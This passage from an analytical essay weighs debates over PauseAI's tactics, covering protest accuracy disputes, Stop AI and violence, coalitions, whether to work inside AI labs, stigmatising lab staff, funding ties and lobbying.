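Some people who want a pause fear that campaigning for one will speed up AI development. One such writer on the EA Forum expected AI to kill everyone within the decade, but thought pause advocacy was about as likely as not to do net harm. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned about powerful AI, and a few listeners decided they should be the ones to build it. The writer worried that governments might react the same way, with far more resources. One reply was that companies were already racing fast enough to end the world, and that governments joining in might even slow them down by dividing up talent and chips. The writer answered that attention to AI could still grow. That was true then, but the worry about drawing attention has lost force as AI has become famous without PauseAI's help.

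Elmore herself considers politicisation the biggest danger. She imagined Trump endorsing "Pause AI" and his opponents then rejecting the idea on principle. She argues that AI will become a party issue anyway and that a broad coalition is the best protection. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs".

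Protest can also lead its opponents to organise. A contributor to Eevee's thread warned in 2024 that the industry had more money and better connections, and would use them if it felt threatened. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds with more than $100 million for candidates who favour AI. Nobody has shown that protesters provoked it, and proposed regulation would have been enough reason to launch it.

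### Slogans and accuracy

On 29 September 2023 Elmore led a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco against what she called irreversible proliferation, the release of powerful models that nobody can take back. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, brought a sign reading "Careful Now". In jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), he said he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He thought any given policy had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse, and shouting for one felt almost dishonest.

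Elmore answered that a slogan gives up specificity but a vague statement can still be true. People who see "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that something can be done, which she thinks is what they most need to know. She found the message of the Meta protest harder to get across than she had expected.

Miles also worried that if campaigners used every available argument, opponents could answer the weakest and appear to win. He believes most technology is good and that AI more capable than people is an exception, so he did not want to use arguments that would apply equally to the internet. By the end he accepted that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause made the world better off. Elmore had met a protest organiser with the opposite view, who was unsure about a pause but confident about advocating one. Miles did later speak at PauseAI's first training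 conference, in 2025.

### The OpenAI protest of February 2024

Five months after the Meta protest, accuracy became the subject of a public quarrel. Elmore had planned a general protest outside OpenAI for 12 February. In January the company removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and then news broke that it would work with the Pentagon. Elmore made ending that work the protest's immediate demand, alongside the usual call for a pause.

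Elmore says she then made a stupid mistake. She had been quoting OpenAI's charter, the company's guiding document, and began writing "charter" when she meant the usage policy, which made the change sound far more serious than it was. When she noticed, she spent hours correcting the materials, added a note about the error and told the protesters. She felt she had handled it honourably, and cried on the night of the protest when she read an accusation that she had deceived people.

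The accusation came from Mikhail Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*. He accepted that the "charter" error was honest and that Elmore had corrected it, but he objected to what the corrected announcement left out. OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools and was in talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Its usage policy covered only its public services, still forbade using them to develop weapons, and had never stopped the company from signing separate contracts. Three participants told Samin afterwards that they were surprised to learn this, and he thought three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they believed OpenAI was helping with military uses of AI. Samin says he warned Elmore at the end of January. He attended the protest anyway, and said he would not have objected to a more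 general one.

Elmore replied in *I made a mistake* that space was short and that many rationalists underestimate the downside of extra words. The two also disagree about how much he had pestered her beforehand and whether she had told him to stop.

A forum user called Jason thought an ordinary reader would assume the work was military in the usual sense and would stop trusting the organisers on learning the truth, whether the text said "charter" or "usage policy". He offered no opinion on Elmore's intentions. She thanked him and conceded that she knew the subject so well that she had not expected people to think of weapons. She later said she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite. Samin was largely right about the effect of the announcement, which had room for a few words about cybersecurity, but the record does not show that Elmore meant to deceive anyone.

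### Stunts and allies

In Eevee's thread, Marcus Abramovitch objected to the tone of PauseAI's protests, calling them "juvenile stunts" that make everyone in AI safety look less serious. He said that protesters called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When another user asked for evidence, he linked to a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Hassabis and Amodei were reckless. A third user pointed out that nobody from PauseAI called anyone evil in the video. Abramovitch agreed that he might have misremembered, but maintained that he was "directionally correct". Ben West thought "reckless" was a tame thing to shout at a protest, and could easily imagine a successful movement shouting it.

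The GM researcher's advice supports West. A feeling of injustice brings people onto the street, which arguments about probabilities rarely do, and to create that feeling a movement has to name somebody who is doing wrong. The researcher also saw that this is riskier for AI than it was for GM crops, because the labs employ many people who share PauseAI's fears, whereas Monsanto employed no allies of the protesters. Campaigners who blame the labs may win over strangers but lose these employees.

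Michaël Trazzi, by contrast, finds PauseAI too easy to ignore. After attending one of its short protests, he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for a week. He told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company by coming every day and "being annoying".

### Coalitions and the "Freeze AI" walkout

Matrice Jacobine, another critic in Eevee's thread, expected PauseAI's allies to pull it away from its own goals. Artists, environmentalists and campaigners against bias all dislike AI, but Jacobine argued that a law against image generators would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that stricter copyright could hurt independent safety researchers who need open data. Jason answered that people worried about existential risk may be too few to defeat the industry alone, and that if they are too weak to steer a coalition, they are probably also too weak to win without one.

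A walkout on 20 October 2026 offers a partial test. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, that August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and campuses, though only about two dozen people came to the one at OpenAI's office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens at one New York college.

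The protesters' concerns were as mixed as Jacobine would have predicted. At OpenAI, one sign called for water for people instead of data centres. In Boston, the planned topics were jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). But the organisers still demanded a stop to AI development, and their sign-up page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quoted lab employees and executives who mostly warned of extinction or loss of control. Existential risk was still part of the coalition's case, and arguably the main part.

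The terms for ending the freeze were looser than PauseAI's. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to MIT students, called for a pause until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. A government could produce such a plan long before anyone could show that a superhuman system was safe. The list of 22 partners is also relevant to Elmore's fear of polarisation, because few Republicans would feel comfortable alongside the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. PauseAI is not on the list, but the public may not notice its absence.

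A narrow demand can attract people too. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He joined one in San Francisco that July because its only demand was that each lab's chief executive promise to pause if all the others did.

### Stop AI and the question of violence

PauseAI forbids violence and does not break the law in its protests. Two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Kirchner had organised the February 2024 OpenAI protest with her. The two men founded Stop AI that year and began illegal but nonviolent protests against OpenAI.

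In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

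That month somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after being told that it would.

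Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of both groups, told Goldman that people who keep announcing the end of humanity should not be surprised when a frightened young follower turns to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and argued that ignoring people's concerns makes extremism more likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, believes nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do". Two incidents are too few to show whether these movements produce more violence than they prevent. They do show that PauseAI's rule has limits, since it binds the group's volunteers but not everyone who reads its warnings.

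## Is more gained by working inside AI companies and government?

Some people who share PauseAI's fears work in the offices that it protests outside. They look for ways to make models safe, test them for dangerous capabilities, or guard them against theft. The argument for taking such a job has four premises:

1. Labs will build advanced AI whether or not people who worry about it take part.
2. Safety staff can change what the labs build.
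3. If a worried person refuses the job, someone less careful will take it.
4. The work does more for safety than for the race between labs.

Hardly anyone defends all four without reservations. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) concludes that "it's complicated". The charity recommends some jobs in safety research, security and company policy, partly because lab employees can study stronger models and use more computing power than outsiders can. It advises against most other jobs, from sales to making models more capable, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. Koehler (2024), introducing the revised advice on the EA Forum, wrote that events of the previous year had made the charity more concerned about lab jobs.

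Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. Greg Colbourn, a PauseAI donor, said this read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Richard Chappell, another reader, answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently.

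### Would someone else build it?

Carlsmith believes the only good reason to try to build superintelligence is that otherwise someone else will. Some of Anthropic's competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so he doubts that the company could stop them by halting its own work. A critic of PauseAI similarly argued in 2026 that individual researchers who see danger in AI can slow the labs only slightly by leaving, because many capable researchers see none.

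Colbourn answered that Carlsmith had overlooked the obvious alternative of working for a treaty that would bind Anthropic and everyone else. He thought Carlsmith would make a good lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith supports such a treaty but doesn't want to rely entirely on one. Most versions of a pause are also meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. That is a good reason to do safety research, but a weaker reason to do it at a lab, unless the work needs a lab's models or, like Carlsmith's, concerns a document that only the lab can adopt.

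80,000 Hours rejects the premise that someone less careful would otherwise take the job, at least as an excuse for harmful work. A lab usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the runner-up would probably do less harm. By the same reasoning, a good candidate should take a job that reduces risk. It therefore helps little to ask who else would take the job before knowing whether the work is harmful.

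It can be hard to know whether even safety research reduces risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, began as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people in the field disagree sharply about which research does.

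Carlsmith imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the version without it. He adds that one has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This is a large qualification, because the company has hired so many of the people who might otherwise be checking its work from outside.

### Money, friends and reputation

Elmore's objection is mainly psychological. She thinks that people who try to change the industry from within are quickly captured, and then help one another rationalise staying. In June 2025 she complained that effective altruists lacked courage, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, broadly agreed. He had struggled with this himself at the company, and said that money, status and peer pressure influence even people who think they are immune.

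80,000 Hours also warns about "golden handcuffs", pay so good that employees stay longer than they think they should. It advises them to keep friends outside the company and always be ready to quit. Carlsmith took similar precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. On the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asked why he would accept shares at all, when he might one day have to judge further training unsafe. It is a good question, because even someone who can afford a large loss has a reason to avoid it.

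Activists also think that safety staff make a lab look more responsible than it is. Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic sends a signal, and he wrote his essay partly to correct it by listing his disagreements with the company. But far more people will hear that a prominent person worried about AI joined Anthropic than will read his long explanation of why this isn't an endorsement.

### What staff have changed

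The record at OpenAI is discouraging. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. Staff had power over the company, but they used it to restore him.

OpenAI had also publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but the team reportedly did not receive it. Several senior safety staff resigned in the spring of 2024, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. This is strong evidence for the activists' claim that a lab can ignore its safety staff, because even a public promise did not get the team what it needed.

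Employees did better on another matter that spring. OpenAI had threatened departing staff with financial loss if they did not sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although this put his shares at risk. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public and caused an outcry. That success required both an insider who knew about the agreements and outsiders who could embarrass the company.

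Anthropic offers better examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to its first responsible scaling policy within about a year. 80,000 Hours counts this as a case of a lab improving its rivals' practice. Carlsmith says that Anthropic also made sacrifices in its early years to avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, though it later stopped doing so. Seven people founded the company after leaving OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety. Leaving gave them control of a lab, but it also added a competitor to the race.

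No safety staff are yet known to have persuaded a leading lab to drop out of the race, and they could only advise whoever made that decision. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Michaël Trazzi, the hunger striker, asked him whether investors would simply replace Dario Amodei with someone who put profits first. As Trazzi understood it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the company's five board seats in November 2024, so investors could not dismiss Amodei on their own. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust and then replace the board.

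### Telling lab employees to quit

VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reports that at the OpenAI protest of February 2024, PauseAI and another group pleaded with engineers leaving for the evening to give up their work. In 2026, protesters from a different campaign, QuitGPT, chanted "Quit your job!" at OpenAI and chalked it on the street. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a general feeling at that protest that OpenAI's employees were complicit in something bad.

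Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants to go much further. In a 2023 essay he predicted that a public backlash could slow AI more than regulation would, by making it shameful to work in the field. Parents would disown AI researchers, landlords would turn them away and investors would desert their employers. He expected many researchers to switch to other kinds of programming, because they were used to high status and had no experience of being hated. The essay, which he entered in an Open Philanthropy contest, took no position on whether such a backlash would be good. But in the comments he was looking for "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for decades without getting anyone hurt. After the attack on Altman's home in 2026, it is hard to believe that anyone could control stigma that precisely.

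By 2025, Miller was openly calling on campaigners to denounce lab employees, including those who work on safety, as traitors to the species (*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, 2025). After some months of shame and ostracism, he wrote, campaigners should offer redemption to those who blow the whistle on their employers. He argued that nobody will believe a company is endangering everyone's children if the people who say so remain on good terms with its staff.

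One commenter replied that this confuses an evil act with an evil person. The commenter was happy to tell researchers that their work was evil, but thought that calling them evil would make it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller answered that a decade of friendly conversation had achieved nothing while salaries kept rising. An alignment researcher at OpenAI then said that the tactic would not work on him. He said he did the job because he took the risk seriously, and that he liked to talk with people who disagreed. But other commenters had been discussing Adolf Eichmann, and he did not want to talk to anyone who compared him to a Nazi.

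That is one man's reaction, and stigma might still deter students who have not yet chosen a career. But it seems badly aimed, because the employees who care most what PauseAI thinks of them are the ones who share its fears. They are probably the first to leave, while colleagues who think the fears are silly stay. In another discussion with Miller, Matrice Jacobine argued that if everyone else shuns AI developers, their social circle will consist of technological optimists. Jacobine thought a boycott of the companies' products would work better. In the same discussion, Miller largely agreed with a milder proposal to stigmatise the people responsible for building dangerous AI rather than everyone associated with it.

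Elmore refuses to be friends with anyone who works for a lab. In her interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, she said that she had called Carlsmith a sellout and that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. She still invites lab employees to contact her if they have secrets to reveal or need help leaving. Some may do so, but most people would rather confide in someone who hasn't condemned them.

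Other campaigners appeal to the same employees. *You should come to the AI protest*, an invitation to a march, tells them that they can send a signal no nurse or artist can, because they understand the technology and are still asking for a slowdown. It suggests that they bring colleagues so that nobody stands out, and warns them to expect some people to shout at them to quit.

### Elmore's break with effective altruism

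Elmore's anger at lab employees grew into anger at the movement many of them came from. In her June 2025 complaint, she said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies, and that many cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world. Denkenberger thought she should blame the minority of effective altruists who want to speed AI up. Chris Leong, another user, agreed that people lacked courage but thought that shouting at them mostly causes strife unless someone has outlined a realistic path for them.

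By Elmore's account, the forum's moderators reprimanded her for being upset with its users, and she mostly stopped commenting. She returned around the end of 2025 with a fundraising post that criticised its readers. She wrote that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. When a reader said that she did not seem open to being persuaded, she agreed. She accused another of threatening to stop caring about AI because she had made him uncomfortable. A third user pointed out that he had made real sacrifices to work on AI risk and had worked with Felix de Simone of PauseAI US on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying.

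Elmore's farewell post, *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, appears to have come after this appeal, judging by the order of her posts on the forum. In it she called herself a hypocrite for telling people they could not change AI companies from within while she tried to change effective altruism from within. She said she would now give up on the movement and turn to the wider public. PauseAI would still work with effective altruists, but on its own terms.

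One reader replied that he had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, and didn't think she should write off people like him. Another donor agreed that some effective altruists were making things worse by developing AI, but thought it unfair to blame them all. Other readers defended her, saying she was really criticizing people who stay friendly with the labs despite expecting them to kill everyone. That complaint is more defensible, but she addressed the post to "you all", and its readers included the donors. She seems to have posted at least one further comment, in an argument about whether effective altruists would have opposed slavery.

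### Who funds PauseAI?

The American organisation has closer ties to this world than her farewell suggests. Elmore says its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. PauseAI US ranked high in a 2024 vote among EA Forum users on where to send donations. It narrowly missed a share of the money, but some donors gave separately after reading the discussion. At the time of the fundraising post, it had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and Elmore hoped to raise $1 million in 2026.

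Open Philanthropy is not on the list. Elmore says it gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and she believes it was protecting Anthropic's interests. It does have ties to the company, as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a note to its careers advice and adds that Open Philanthropy is its own largest donor, which is a reason to read that advice with some care. But a funder that merely preferred other projects would also refuse, and Tallinn's case shows that someone with a stake in Anthropic may still fund protests against it.

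Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, an organisation that brings people into AI safety work. That total is more than 100 times PauseAI US's projected annual budget.

### Lobbyists and constituents

Working for a government avoids most of the objections to working for a lab, because a civil servant has no shares in Anthropic and does not help it build anything. 80,000 Hours recommends working at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. These institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match the labs' pay. Think tanks and professional lobbying offer another route. Their supporters argue that donors get more for each dollar they give to this work than for each dollar they give to protests, because a few experienced people in Washington know which committee matters and what wording can pass.

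SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, gives this argument some support. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Policy specialists helped shape the bill, and both houses of the legislature passed it, bringing it much closer to becoming binding law than anything PauseAI has proposed. More than a hundred current and former lab employees asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The industry lobbied hard against it, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

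PauseAI replies that professionals need public pressure behind them. Newsom's veto fits that argument, since he might have decided differently if he had expected to lose votes over it. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the labs when he thinks it improves safety, also found that the policy staff he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. He expected that people who hide their opinions on the way to power would be ignored once they had it.

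A reader of the fundraising post asked Elmore for figures on PauseAI's successes and costs. Those figures would be useful, but a fair comparison with professional lobbying would also require knowing how likely each bill was to pass without help from activists or lobbyists, which nobody knows.

PauseAI also does its own lobbying. At a conference in Washington in 2026, de Simone arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 volunteers. The volunteers asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about the risk of extinction. They also made a more moderate request, for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that was stuck in committee. Connor Leahy advised them to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because the Senate has to ratify a treaty. A participant from the Machine Intelligence Research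 Institute, a longstanding AI safety organisation, thought this was the kind of detail one expects from a think tank, and noted that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

He enjoyed working in pairs, with one person explaining the technology and the other the policy. His best meeting may have been the one where he and de Simone spoke to the office of a congresswoman from Texas on behalf of a constituent who could not attend. He found it hard to say how much the meetings had achieved, because making visitors feel heard is part of a congressional aide's job.
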